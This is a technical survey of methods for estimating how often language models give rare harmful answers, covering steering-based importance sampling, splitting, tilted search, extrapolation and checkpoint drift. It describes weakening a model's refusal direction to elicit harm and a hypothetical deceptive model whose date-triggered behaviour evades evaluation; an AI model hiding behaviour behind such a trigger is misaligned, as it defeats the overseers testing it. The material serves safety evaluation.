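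The variance formula gives an even larger sample size, about 8.1 million for a relative standard error of 10 percent in this example. *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026) explains the gap by noting that variance depends heavily on rare, huge weights, whereas KL averages the logarithms of the weights, which reduces the influence of the largest ones. The paper also gives a case where the variance is infinite but the KL is finite.

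Rarity alone doesn't necessarily make an event's probability hard to estimate. Beh and colleagues study the probability that a normally distributed quantity exceeds a distant threshold. As the threshold moves further out, the KL for the best normal proposal approaches only 0.42 nats, so the required sample size barely grows. They don't know whether this holds for events of other shapes, and harmful text is much less regular than the tail of a normal distribution.

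### Steering open models toward harm

Angell and colleagues first measured how often ordinary sampling produces harmful answers. They drew 10,000 answers from each of five chat models to each of the 313 StrongREJECT prompts, at temperature 1 and without jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around safety training). A small judge model scored each answer from 0 to 1, and answers scoring at least 0.75 counted as harmful. They also collected one greedy answer per prompt, generated by always picking the most probable next token.

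| Model | Prompts with a harmful greedy answer | Prompts with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The ranking of the models also depended on the number of samples. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer prompts than Qwen2.5-7B at first, but to more of them after about 1,000 samples per prompt.

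Angell and colleagues built proposals using activation steering, which changes a model's internal activations while it generates text. They compared average activations on harmful and harmless requests to find a direction associated with refusing, then weakened the activations' component along that direction. Stronger steering produces more harmful answers, but it also moves the proposal further from the tested model and makes the importance weights more uneven.

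Two adjustments make the proposal more like the tested model. Mixing blends the two models' next-token probabilities, with a share $\alpha$ from the tested model, so no token's ratio can exceed $1/\alpha$. This rules out infinite weights, but the guarantee is weak, because at $\alpha=0.1$ the limit for a 100-token answer is still $10^{100}$. Switching has the steered model write the first few tokens and the tested model write the rest, much like the proposal with the fixed opening. Tokens after the switch have a ratio of 1, so they add nothing to the spread of the weights.

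They chose the steering strength, the blend and the switching point by minimizing $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_E\,\|\,q_\phi)$, where $\phi$ stands for the three settings. This is the divergence in Chatterjee and Diaconis's theorem. Written out,

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_E\,\|\,q_\phi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi_E}[\ln\pi_E]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_E}[\ln q_\phi]$$

Only the last term depends on the settings. The best settings therefore give the highest average log-probability to harmful answers, weighted by how often the tested model writes each one. Statisticians call this the cross-entropy method. Angell and colleagues estimated the average by importance sampling from a random set of steered proposals on a tenth of the prompts, then used the best settings for every prompt. If none of those proposals ever writes a false refusal, for instance, false refusals have no influence on the choice of settings.

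With 1,000 samples per prompt, importance sampling gave estimates that generally agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary samples. Angell and colleagues report that it needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and they could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples. They also tested two problems that arise on harmless questions, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and made-up facts. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as ordinary sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was larger for sycophancy, which was rarer.

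Judge errors affect both methods. If a judge wrongly labels one harmless answer in 10,000 as harmful, a prompt that never elicits harm still has a 63 percent chance of getting at least one "harmful" label in 10,000 answers, so the right-hand column of the table may be somewhat too high. Importance sampling can amplify such an error. If a proposal refuses half the time, an ordinary refusal has a weight of about 2, and one mislabeled refusal among 1,000 samples adds 0.002 to the estimate, which is 2,000 times the true probability in the running example.

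### Rewordings and unseen prompts

Angell and colleagues next had the chatbot Grok-3 write 25 rewordings of each of 309 prompts. It refused to reword the other four, which concerned biosecurity. These ordinary paraphrases often changed the estimated probability of harm by several orders of magnitude. For one request, the estimate for Phi-4 went from 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in 1,000.

Angell and colleagues confirmed the pattern with ordinary sampling. For each prompt in a subset of 100, they drew 100 answers to the original wording and 100 to the rewording with the highest estimate. The share of prompts with at least one harmful answer rose from 11 to 61 percent for Llama-3.1-8B, from 5 to 31 percent for Phi-4 and from 17 to 64 percent for Qwen2.5-7B. Rewording a prompt can change the probability of a harmful answer more than a hundredfold drift does, so an estimate for a single prompt is a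 poor guide to how a model will behave in use.

Estimates for many prompts are more useful. Let $F(\tau)$ be the share of prompts on which the probability of harm is at most $\tau$. If $n$ new prompts come independently from the same source, the chance that at least one of them exceeds $\tau$ is

$$1-F(\tau)^n$$

If 1 percent of prompts have a harm probability above $\tau$, 300 new prompts have a 95 percent chance of including at least one of them. Angell and colleagues estimated $F$ from 30 percent of their 7,725 rewordings and accurately predicted the worst case among the rest. They split the rewordings at random, which made the test easier because nearly every request in the test group also had other wordings in the group used for the estimate. Prompts on new subjects could behave differently.

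The method requires access to the model's weights, which outside evaluators often lack. Angell and colleagues also tested only single-turn conversations with models that don't reason before answering. They show how to extend the formula to reasoning models and longer conversations, but each sample's weight must then cover all the reasoning or all the turns, and the weights can become more uneven as the number of tokens grows.

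### Training the proposal in stages

Choosing a steered proposal takes some harmful samples, and for very rare events even the steered models may produce none. Iterative unalignment, the method that Yang and colleagues propose, trains the proposal without any. It starts from a copy of the tested model with a small set of extra trainable weights. At each of 300 steps, the proposal writes 128 answers, and training adjusts the extra weights to increase the average of

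$$S(y)-\lambda\sum_t\mathrm{KL}\big(q(\cdot\mid y_{<t})\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid y_{<t})\big)$$

$S$ is the surrogate, a smooth score that rises as the event becomes more likely, even if none of the 128 answers contains the event. The sum is the full-vocabulary KL estimate described earlier, with the proposal as the model being trained and the tested model as the reference. This KL penalty discourages the proposal from concentrating on the few versions of the event that are easiest to reach.

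Yang and colleagues adjust the strength $\lambda$ during training according to how uneven the weights are. They measure this with the effective sample size, $(\sum w)^2/\sum w^2$, which equals the number of answers if all weights are the same and 1 if a single weight dominates. They raise $\lambda$ when the effective sample size is below a target and lower it when it is above. Until a tenth of the answers contain the event, they compute it over the whole batch, and the target is 0.5 percent of the batch size. With a batch of 128, the effective sample size can't go below 0.8 percent of the batch size, so $\lambda$ can only fall during this stage. After that, they use only the answers that contain the event, and the target is 10 percent. Once training ends, they freeze the proposal and draw fresh samples for the estimate.

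Yang and colleagues also tried a penalty computed on the tested model's own rollouts. For one of the rarest events, the proposal still concentrated on a few versions of the event, because those rollouts almost never contained it. A KL penalty in ordinary training is weak on rare outputs for the same reason.

They tested the method on 319 events with GPT-2 Small, which has about 120 million parameters, and a 2.6-billion-parameter Gemma-2 model. Most of the events were the appearance of a particular token $v$ in a text of 10 to 50 tokens. They chose such events because the true probability is easy to calculate without waiting for the token to appear. Each ordinary rollout contributes

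$$\sum_t\pi(v\mid y_{<t})\;1[v\text{ has not appeared before position }t]$$

which adds up the chances that $v$ appears for the first time at each position. About a million rollouts measured a probability of 1.1 in a billion with a standard error of 1.3 percent. Counting appearances would take around 100 billion rollouts to reach even 10 percent.

The table shows how many samples it took for 95 percent of estimates to fall within a factor of ten of the true value. Each row is an average over ten events with probabilities between one in 100 million and one in 10 million.

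| Model and text length | Samples with iterative unalignment | Ordinary rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, 10 tokens | 349 | 87 million |
| GPT-2 Small, 30 tokens | 255 | 77 million |
| GPT-2 Small, 50 tokens | 1,103 | 92 million |
| Gemma-2, 10 tokens | 1,445 | 135 million |

Training the proposal takes much longer than drawing these samples, but for GPT-2 the method still cut computing time by a factor of about 950 to 1,750. On 10-token texts, the whole procedure took about four minutes per event on one graphics processor, compared with more than four and a half days for ordinary sampling. Ordinary sampling is more efficient for common events. For an event with a probability of 2.6 in 1,000, the method took about 60 times as much computing.

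Events with several parts were harder to estimate. The best saving, including training, was 35-fold when three given tokens had to appear in a fixed order and 11-fold when they could appear in any order. One any-order event took 4,096 samples, while a rarer fixed-order event took 1,152. The proposal has to cover every order evenly, and a harmful answer can take far more forms than three tokens in any order.

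Yang and colleagues compared their method with several earlier approaches. On 50-token texts, their versions of the cross-entropy method, which search for a steering direction by trial and error, were no more efficient than ordinary sampling. A version of twisted sequential Monte Carlo, which copies promising partial texts and drops the others, did slightly worse than ordinary sampling. A reweighted search without a separate proposal found no events rarer than about one in 100,000.

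Yang and colleagues didn't run the method of Angell and colleagues, because it needs examples of the target behavior. The two reported savings aren't comparable, since ordinary sampling needs more samples as events get rarer. A proposal of the same quality saves 10,000 times as much at a probability of one in 100 million as at one in 10,000. Steering has produced estimates for real harmful answers, whereas iterative unalignment would first need a suitable surrogate for harm. Yang and colleagues suggest scoring a necessary condition, such as a delete command when the event is unauthorized deletion of data. In a preliminary test, errors grew as the surrogate matched the event less closely.

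### Below the reach of ordinary sampling

Angell and colleagues could check their estimates only on prompts where 10,000 ordinary samples contained at least one harmful answer. They left out the other prompts, so the smallest reference value was one in 10,000. That value is imprecise, because one harmful answer in 10,000 samples is consistent with any probability from about 2.5 to 560 in a million. Leaving out prompts with no harmful samples also distorts the comparison. If the true probability is one in 100,000, about nine in ten reference values are zero and get excluded, and the rest are at least ten times too high.

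The agreement therefore supports the method down to about one in 10,000. The estimate of 5 in a trillion for Phi-4 is more than seven orders of magnitude lower, and it is better read as a lower limit. Because $\hat p$ is never negative and averages at most $p$, Markov's inequality gives

$$P(\hat p\ge 20\,p)\;\le\;\frac{\mathbb{E}[\hat p]}{20\,p}\;\le\;\frac1{20}$$

An evaluator can thus be 95 percent confident that the true probability is at least a twentieth of the estimate, no matter which harmful answers the proposal misses. Importance sampling gives no upper limit without further assumptions about the proposal, so the evaluator has to use the rule of three, which gives 3 in 10,000 if none of 10,000 ordinary samples is harmful. For the Phi-4 prompt, the upper limit would be about a billion times the lower one.

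Iterative unalignment shows that importance sampling can work at probabilities of one in a billion when the event has a simple definition and a matching surrogate. It doesn't show that a proposal built for harmful answers covers every form they take. A poor estimator can also look good even when the true values are known. For one token with a probability near one in 10 billion, Yang and colleagues found that the estimates were widely scattered and mostly too low. Yet this token showed the largest improvement over ordinary sampling by mean squared relative error, a standard measure, because the relative error of an underestimate can't exceed 100 percent. Yang and colleagues therefore measure errors in orders of magnitude.

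Evaluators can look for gaps in a proposal's coverage. Angell and colleagues mention prompting and fine-tuning as other ways to make an unsafe proposal, and if two proposals built differently give very different estimates, at least one is missing some harmful answers. Evaluators can also compute weights for harmful answers found through red-teaming or user reports, even if the proposal has not produced them. In the example with false refusals, a single false refusal reported by a user would have a weight 90,000 times that of the open answers, which would show the evaluator that 1,000 samples were far too few.

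## Estimating a rare event by splitting, reweighted search or extrapolation

Importance sampling tends to underestimate the probability of harmful answers when the proposal distribution rarely produces some kinds of them. Splitting needs no separate proposal because it samples only from the tested model, but it uses most of the computation on partial answers that seem more likely to become harmful.

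### Six stages of one in ten

Suppose an answer becomes harmful only by passing six stages, each with probability 0.1. If $E_k$ means that the answer has passed stage $k$, the probability of harm is

$$p=P(E_1)\,P(E_2\mid E_1)\cdots P(E_6\mid E_5)=0.1^6=10^{-6}$$

An evaluator starts 1,000 answers, each with a weight of 1/1,000. About 100 pass the first stage. The evaluator drops the others, makes ten copies of each survivor and divides its weight by ten. The tested model then continues all 1,000 copies, which soon diverge because the model picks tokens at random. After five rounds of copying, each partial answer has a weight of $10^{-8}$. About 100 of them pass the last stage, and their weights add up to one in a million.

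If all survivors of a stage have the same chance of passing the next one, each stage adds $0.9/(0.1\times1{,}000)=0.009$ to the relative variance. The total is 0.054, which gives a relative standard error of 23 percent. With stages of equal length, the run generates as much text as 1,000 complete answers. Ordinary sampling would need about 18.5 million answers for the same accuracy.

*Interpretable Causal Discovery via Causal-Effect Constraints* (2026) traces the method to a 1951 paper by Kahn and Harris. An evaluator can set the stages in advance or, as *Sequential Monte Carlo for Resilient Networks* (2026) describes, place each one so that a fixed share of the samples passes it.

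Splitting loses its advantage when there are no intermediate stages between a refusal and a harmful answer. In the running example, the model begins a compliant answer once in 100,000 samples. If a single token decides whether it does so, there is a 99 percent chance that none of the 1,000 partial answers in a run will have a compliant opening, which would leave nothing useful to copy.

Splitting also needs a score to identify which partial answers are progressing toward a harmful one. The ideal score is the probability that the answer will eventually become harmful. Yang and colleagues point out that, before the first token, this score is the same probability the evaluator is trying to estimate. Training a network to predict the score would require harmful examples, which ordinary sampling rarely produces.

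### Weighted Ensemble

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) adapts a splitting method from molecular simulation. The tested model extends a fixed number of partial answers to a checkpoint, and the algorithm sorts them into groups. The algorithm then draws about the same number of copies from each occupied group, whatever the group's total weight. It picks members in proportion to their weights and divides the group's weight equally among the copies.

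For example, suppose 998 of 1,000 equally weighted partial answers look like refusals and two look promising. Resampling gives each group 500 of the 1,000 places. Each promising copy then has a weight of 0.000004, and each refusal has a weight of about 0.002. The model generates 500 continuations, instead of two, from the two promising partial answers.

The estimate is unbiased for any number of answers and any way of grouping them. To see why, let $\psi(x_i)$ be the probability that partial answer $x_i$ ends in harm, let $w_i$ be its weight, and consider

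$$S=\sum_i w_i\,\psi(x_i)$$

At the start every answer is empty, so $S=p$. Extending the answers leaves the average of $S$ unchanged, because a 20 percent chance of harm can become 40 percent or zero with equal odds but still averages 20. Copying leaves it unchanged too. In a group with total weight $W$ and $n$ places, the expected total after copying is

$$n\cdot\frac{W}{n}\sum_i\frac{w_i}{W}\,\psi(x_i)=\sum_i w_i\,\psi(x_i)$$

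At the end, $\psi$ is 1 for harmful answers and 0 for the rest, so the estimate $S$ is the total weight of the harmful answers.

Grouping does affect the variance. Each round of copying adds $W^2V/n$ per group, where $V$ is the variance of $\psi$ within the group, so grouping works best when the answers in each group have similar chances of ending in harm. Most partial answers still look harmless early on, which makes a toxicity score a poor guide at that stage. Liu and colleagues therefore also tried a hybrid that groups answers by the model's hidden states at first and by the toxicity score later.

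They tested this on toxic stories from a 33-million-parameter model. For one prompt, they used about a million ordinary rollouts to estimate the probability at 12.4 in a million. They then used each method to make repeated estimates from 14,336 samples.

| Method | Average estimate, per million | Standard deviation of one run, per million | Efficiency relative to ordinary sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
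| Weighted Ensemble, best hybrid | 12.9 | 20.0 | 2.2 |
| Weighted Ensemble, toxicity score only | 18.6 | 47.9 | 0.4 |
| Weighted Ensemble, random groups | 21.4 | 70.0 | 0.2 |
| Steered proposal from Angell and colleagues | 16.7 | 37.2 | 0.6 |
| Twisted sequential Monte Carlo | 13.7 | 43.1 | 0.5 |

The last column divides the variance of ordinary sampling by each method's variance. (Liu and colleagues report this ratio only for Weighted Ensemble; the last two figures are calculated from the standard deviations.) The best version is only about as precise as ordinary sampling with twice as many rollouts, and the typical error of a single run is still larger than the probability being estimated. The averages' closeness to the reference value is also partly luck, because that value comes from only about 13 toxic stories and is uncertain by more than a quarter.

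Liu and colleagues also tested Llama-3.1-8B on harmful requests, with 1,024 samples per estimate. In the three categories they report in detail, the hybrid's estimates came within 14 to 26 percent of the reference values. But those values were between 2.5 and 38 in 1,000, common enough for ordinary sampling to find harmful answers with the same number of samples. The experiments don't show that the hybrid needs far fewer samples when harmful answers are very rare.

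Weighted Ensemble has a clearer advantage when the definition of harm changes. Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity threshold after sampling, which raised the true probability for another prompt from 44 to 289 in a million. Weighted Ensemble's estimates from the old samples were within 1 to 14 percent of the new value. The proposals designed for the original event gave estimates about 60 percent too low, because they rarely generated the milder stories that now counted.

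### Splitting over prompts

An evaluator can also keep the model's output deterministic and split over prompts. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) does this without access to the tested model's internals. The method draws a short list of random numbers and converts it to a prompt using the token vectors of a separate open model. The tested model answers, and a score measures how long or repetitive the answer is. The algorithm keeps the highest-scoring prompts, makes small random changes to their underlying numbers, and repeats with a higher score threshold.

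If a tenth of the prompts pass each of three thresholds and 40 percent reach the target in a final round, the estimated probability is $0.1^3\times0.4$, or 4 in 10,000. Eshra and colleagues obtained estimates with as few as 200 queries and tested 12 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. But these prompts are strings of tokens chosen by a formula, and the results varied a lot with the open model used to make them. Eshra and colleagues use the probabilities to compare models under controlled conditions, not to estimate how often users will see the behavior.

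### Searching a tilted distribution

Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, make rare answers common by multiplying each answer's probability by a factor that depends on a score $s$:

$$\pi_\lambda(y)=\frac{\pi(y)\,e^{\lambda s(y)}}{Z(\lambda)}$$

This is the same formula as the optimum under a KL penalty, with the tested model as the reference, the score as the reward and $\lambda=1/\beta$, but here nobody trains a model to produce it.

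Dorman and colleagues sample from this distribution with Markov chain Monte Carlo, which repeatedly revises a single answer. Each step cuts the answer at a random point and has the tested model write a new ending. If answers have a fixed length and the cut is uniformly random, the chain keeps the new version whenever it scores at least as high as the old one. If the new version scores lower by $d$, the chain keeps it with probability $e^{-\lambda d}$ and otherwise returns to the old one. After enough steps, the chain visits answers in the proportions given by $\pi_\lambda$.

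The evaluator then has to recover the original probability. Suppose harmful answers score 1, all others score 0, and $\lambda$ is 13.8, so the reweighting multiplies the odds of a harmful answer by about a million. If half of the answers in the chain are harmful, the reweighted odds are 1 to 1 and the original odds were about a million times lower, so the original probability was about one in a million.

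With a more detailed score, the constant $Z(\lambda)$ is unknown. Dorman and colleagues therefore run chains at several values of $\lambda$, add ordinary rollouts, and combine everything with a method from chemistry called MBAR, the multistate Bennett acceptance ratio:

$$\hat p=\sum_i\frac{1_E(y_i)}{\sum_k N_k\,e^{\lambda_k s(y_i)}/Z(\lambda_k)}$$

The outer sum runs over all samples, and $N_k$ is the number drawn at $\lambda_k$. The denominator measures how heavily the combined samples overrepresent an answer, so dividing by it corrects for the search. Replacing $1_E$ with $e^{\lambda_j s(y_i)}$ gives one equation for each unknown $Z(\lambda_j)$, and a computer solves the equations together. The ordinary rollouts have $\lambda=0$ and $Z=1$, which fixes the scale of the other $Z$ values.

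Their test measured how often an 8-million-parameter model trained on children's stories writes text that is hard to read, as scored by a formula based on word and sentence length. The tilted search and ordinary sampling each generated about 400 million tokens. The tilted search estimated probabilities orders of magnitude smaller than 4 million ordinary answers could measure.

The least readable stories it produced often repeated one syllable dozens of times. The model gave this text a fairly high probability, even though no human writes like that and it was far outside the training data.

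To check their estimates, Dorman and colleagues dropped the first tenth of each chain, discarded samples from values of $\lambda$ where the chains disagreed, and resampled whole chains to get confidence intervals. They also compared estimates from half of each chain with estimates from the whole chain. In parts of the tail, the difference was nearly as large as the estimate itself, so they consider those estimates reliable only to about an order of magnitude.

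The score has to change gradually. With the 0-or-1 score in the example above, a chain that starts at a refusal might need a million rewrites to reach one harmful answer, after which it would almost never leave. Dorman and colleagues recommend using a smoother score in such cases, perhaps from a reward model, but they didn't test one on harmful answers.

### Recombining activations

Extrapolation estimates an event's probability without producing the event. For language models, this work began when Wu and Hilton posed a narrower problem, which is to estimate how often one particular token is the model's top choice for the next token when prompts are drawn at random from a known distribution. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, study the same problem for probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000.

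Wu and Hilton's method, quadratic logit decomposition, records the model's final hidden state on $n$ prompts. It rescales these states so that their components are uncorrelated, then splits each into a part $a$, which lies along a direction that makes the target token more likely, and a remainder $b$. Pairing every $a$ with every $b$ gives $n^2$ artificial states, and the estimate is the share of them that would produce the token. Ten thousand prompts give 100 million combinations, enough to estimate a probability of one in 10 million even if none of the prompts produced the token.

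The method assumes that the two parts are independent, but uncorrelated quantities can still be dependent. Suppose that one prompt in 10,000 strongly favors the target token and one in 10,000 leaves every other token weak. If the model outputs the target token only when both happen, the method estimates a probability of one in 100 million. The true probability is one in 10,000 if the two always happen together, and zero if they never do.

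*Low probability estimation*, a summary of a talk by Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, reports that the best versions of importance sampling did better than quadratic logit decomposition on transformers with one to four layers. Parulekar and Liu found more of a tradeoff. For the rarest tokens, importance sampling often found no prompt that produced the token and returned zero, while quadratic logit decomposition tended to overestimate. They also object that the original comparison handled zeros by adjusting each method's estimates using the true probabilities, which a real evaluator would not have.

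Parulekar and Liu instead apply splitting to the hidden states, moving samples toward the target token in stages while keeping them close to a distribution fitted to ordinary states. When over- and underestimates counted about equally, this method did better than quadratic logit decomposition on the one- and four-layer models and about the same on the two-layer model. When underestimates counted much more, quadratic logit decomposition could do better because it tended to overestimate. The splitting method's accuracy depends on the fitted distribution, which may be wrong in the tail.

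### Forecasting the worst prompt

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolate from a small set of prompts to the worst prompt in a much larger one. They first measure the probability $p$ of a harmful answer to each prompt and convert it to a score:

$$\psi=-\ln(-\ln p)$$

Extreme value theory, the statistics of maximums, suggests that for many distributions the share of prompts scoring above $\psi$ eventually falls by a constant factor for each unit of $\psi$. Jones and colleagues fit a straight line to the logarithm of that share, using the ten highest-scoring prompts:

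$$\ln P(\text{score}>\psi)\approx a\psi+b,\qquad a<0$$

The worst of $n$ prompts should be near the score that a share $1/n$ of prompts exceed. Setting the left side to $-\ln n$ and solving for $\psi$ gives

$$\psi_n=-\frac{\ln n+b}{a},\qquad -\ln p_n=e^{-\psi_n}=e^{b/a}\,n^{1/a}$$

So each tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies $-\ln p_n$ by the same factor.

| Number of prompts (illustrative) | Probability of harm on the worst prompt |
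|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in a million |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 60 |

The first two rows stand for measurements and the last two for the forecast, in which $-\ln p_n$ falls by a third each time.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. About 72 percent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value, but the average error was about a factor of 50, so some misses were very large. The method underestimated the risk 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method that fits a normal distribution to all the scores.

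Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which a model can score without generating anything. That leaves out every other wording. A smaller test sampled up to 500 answers per prompt from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked each for a keyword. The forecasts correctly predicted 75 percent of the time whether the worst prompt's probability would exceed one half. But 500 samples can't measure a probability far below one in 500, so very rare answers would still need importance sampling or splitting on each prompt.

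*Training ML Models with Predictable Failures* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) explains why the forecasts tend to be too high. With only ten points, random variation in the top scores biases the extrapolated line upward for nearly any realistic sample size. This error is on the safe side. The shape of the tail can strengthen or partly cancel the bias. In real chatbot conversations, that shape varied widely depending on what the score measured.

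### Following a path from a less safe model

Pernice and Aranguri, in *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, extrapolate on a fixed prompt instead. They used Qwen 3 4B and an "abliterated" version, from which somebody had removed the internal direction associated with refusing. At every token, they blend the two models' scores:

$$\text{score}_\alpha=\alpha\,\text{score}_{\text{original}}+(1-\alpha)\,\text{score}_{\text{abliterated}}$$

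At $\alpha=0$ the blend is the abliterated model, and at $\alpha=1$ it is the original. (Logit amplification, which exaggerates the difference between two models, uses the same formula with $\alpha$ outside this range.) They found that the logarithm of the compliance rate was roughly linear in $\alpha$ wherever the rate was below 50 percent. For example, if the compliance rate is 10 percent at $\alpha=0.5$ and 1 percent at $\alpha=0.6$, extrapolating the line gives a rate of one in a million at $\alpha=1$.

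Their algorithm starts at $\alpha=0.95$ and moves toward the abliterated model, taking ten rollouts at each step, until at least half comply. It then moves back, taking up to 100 rollouts per step, until none comply, and fits a line to the rates in between. With at most 100 rollouts, the lowest nonzero rate it can measure is 1 percent. In the example, the fit would mostly cover rates between 1 and 50 percent and would have to be extrapolated over the remaining four orders of magnitude. If the true slope halved after $\alpha=0.7$, the true rate would be about 32 times the estimate.

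Stopping at the first zero can also bias the fit. A blend that complies in an average of 1 in 1,000 rollouts has about a 10 percent chance of complying at least once in 100. When it does, the fit uses a rate at least ten times the true rate.

Pernice and Aranguri report that the method needs up to 30 times fewer rollouts than ordinary sampling. That figure is based on how well the method ranks prompts, not on how accurately it estimates rates. They took harmful requests from the HarmBench test that Qwen never complied with in 100 rollouts, and divided them by whether it complied at least once in 100,000. They then computed the AUROC, the chance that a random prompt from the group with compliance gets a higher estimate than one from the other group. The AUROC depends only on the order of the estimates, so multiplying them all by 1,000 would not change it.

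An evaluator can still use a good ranking to decide which prompts should get more rollouts. The method also beat importance sampling in this test, but the importance sampler used the abliterated model directly as the proposal, without the blending and switching that Angell and colleagues used to keep the weights more even.

### Choosing a method

| Method | Access needed | Rarity tested | Bias | Warning sign |
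|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted Ensemble | Ability to continue partial answers; hidden states for the best version | About 1 in 80,000 | None on average, but single runs vary widely | Repeated runs disagree, or most of the weight descends from one opening |
| Tilted search | Ability to continue partial answers | Far below the reach of 4 million rollouts | Shrinks as chains get longer | Chains disagree, or doubling their length changes the estimate |
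| Quadratic logit decomposition | Hidden states and output weights | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a billion | Usually too high | Estimates for more common tokens don't match ordinary sampling |
| Forecast across prompts | A probability for each prompt | Up to 1,000 times as many prompts | Usually too high | A forecast from part of the test set misses the worst prompt in the rest |
| Blending with a less safe model | Token scores from both models | About 1 in 100,000 | Depends on whether the line stays straight | The points curve, or another unsafe model gives a different estimate |

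Estimates from Weighted Ensemble and the tilted search approach the right answer as an evaluator uses more computation, but this doesn't fix an extrapolation whose assumption is wrong. With a thousand more rollouts per blend, an evaluator could measure the line between the two Qwen models more precisely, but still wouldn't know whether it stays straight beyond the last measured point.

None of the warning signs is conclusive. Ten runs of Weighted Ensemble can give similar estimates because all ten missed the same kind of harmful answer. The same can happen with importance sampling.

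### Behavior behind a trigger

A smooth trend is weak evidence about behavior that appears only under a specific condition. Hilton's example is a deceptive model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Tests on ordinary prompts would show consistently very low risk and no sign of the later change.

Forecasts across prompts can easily go wrong in this way. Suppose one prompt in 10,000 contains a trigger that makes a harmful answer nearly certain. An evaluation with 1,000 prompts has a 90 percent chance of containing no trigger, and the forecast in the earlier table for the worst of 100,000 prompts would then stay at one in 60. But 100,000 real prompts would include about ten with the trigger. The method is usually biased upward, but Schwarzer and Niekum show that missing a rare group of high-risk prompts can outweigh that bias and make the forecast too low. Jones and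 colleagues didn't test the method on deployment prompts that differed in kind from the evaluation prompts.

The trigger can be accidental. If the word limit in the birthday request made the OLMo 2 model more likely to comply, a test set without word limits would miss the change.

Blending with a less safe model has a similar weakness. Removing the refusal direction makes a model comply with harmful requests, but it may not activate a hidden behavior that depends on a date. Every blend would then behave well on ordinary prompts, leaving no trend to extrapolate. Splitting and tilted search remain valid for the prompt under test, but they can't find the harmful behavior if that prompt lacks the trigger, unless the model can write the trigger itself, for example by guessing a date while reasoning. A search could then reach the behavior in principle, but the progress score might not rise until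 the date appeared.

Schwarzer and Niekum propose training models so that their failures are easier to forecast. They tested this on a model that had to keep a password secret, using mostly ordinary prompts and a few adversarial ones. The forecasts became much more accurate. An early version of the method often made models predictable by making them fail more, so Schwarzer and Niekum blocked updates that would have increased the risk on any prompt. However, the training prompts included the rare adversarial kind, which a developer can't include without knowing the trigger.

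Hilton argues that examining a model's internals is more promising for such cases than sampling its behavior, because whatever detects the trigger must be somewhere in the network. But in his team's experiments on small models, methods that only observed behavior gave better estimates.

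## Measuring drift between two checkpoints

Drift is the ratio between the reference model's and the trained model's rates of harmful answers, so an error in either rate carries over to the ratio.

### Scoring a fixed list of answers

The test that takes the least compute uses no sampling. An evaluator takes a list of harmful answers, perhaps from earlier red-teaming, and computes the probability of each under both models. The log-ratios show whether training made those exact answers more or less probable. For each model, the total probability of the listed answers is also a lower bound on its rate of harmful answers.

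This test can get even the direction of the drift wrong. Suppose that, in the running example, every answer on the list and nine-tenths of all harmful answers open with "Sure". If training then rewards answers that leave out such openings, the listed answers could become less likely while harmful answers as a whole become more likely.

| Harmful answers (illustrative) | Reference model, per million | Trained model, per million | Drift ratio |
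|---|---|---|---|
| Opening with "Sure" | 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.5 |
| All other openings | 0.1 | 29.55 | 296 |
| Total | 1 | 30 | 30 |

Every listed answer becomes half as probable, while the event as a whole becomes 30 times as probable.

The trouble lies in how the evaluator chose the list. An event's drift ratio is an average of its answers' drift ratios, weighted by how often the reference model writes each one:

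$$\frac{\pi(E)}{\pi_0(E)}=\sum_{y\in E}\frac{\pi_0(y)}{\pi_0(E)}\cdot\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

For the values in the table, this gives $0.9\times0.5+0.1\times295.5=30$. A list of 50 harmful answers sampled from the reference model itself would almost certainly include a few with other openings, and their high ratios would reveal the rise. But the reference model gives a harmful answer only once in a million rollouts, so collecting 50 takes about 50 million rollouts.

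### One set of samples, two sets of weights

Importance sampling avoids most of that work, and the same samples can serve both models. The evaluator draws $N$ answers from a shared proposal $q$, has a judge label each answer once, and scores the harmful ones under both models. The estimated drift ratio is

$$\hat R=\frac{\sum_i 1_E(y_i)\,\pi(y_i)/q(y_i)}{\sum_i 1_E(y_i)\,\pi_0(y_i)/q(y_i)}$$

The proposal has to cover the harmful answers of both models. One way is to make an unsafe version of each, for instance with the steering that Angell and colleagues used, and flip a fair coin before each sample to choose which one generates it. If $u_0$ and $u_1$ are the unsafe versions, the proposal is $q=\tfrac12u_0+\tfrac12u_1$. An answer's weight is then at most twice what it would be if the proposal were only the unsafe version that gives that answer the higher probability.

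To get an interval, note that the error in $\ln\hat R$ is roughly the relative error of the numerator minus that of the denominator. Both come from the same samples, so much of the noise can cancel. Write $\pi_E$, $\pi_{0,E}$ and $q_E$ for the three distributions over harmful answers only. The variance is then

$$\mathrm{Var}(\ln\hat R)\approx\frac{1}{N\,q(E)}\;\mathbb{E}_{q_E}\!\left[\left(\frac{\pi_E-\pi_{0,E}}{q_E}\right)^2\right]$$

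If training makes every harmful answer 30 times as probable, $\pi_E$ equals $\pi_{0,E}$ and the variance is zero, so a single harmful sample gives the exact ratio. The estimate is noisy only when training changes the harmful answers' probabilities relative to each other.

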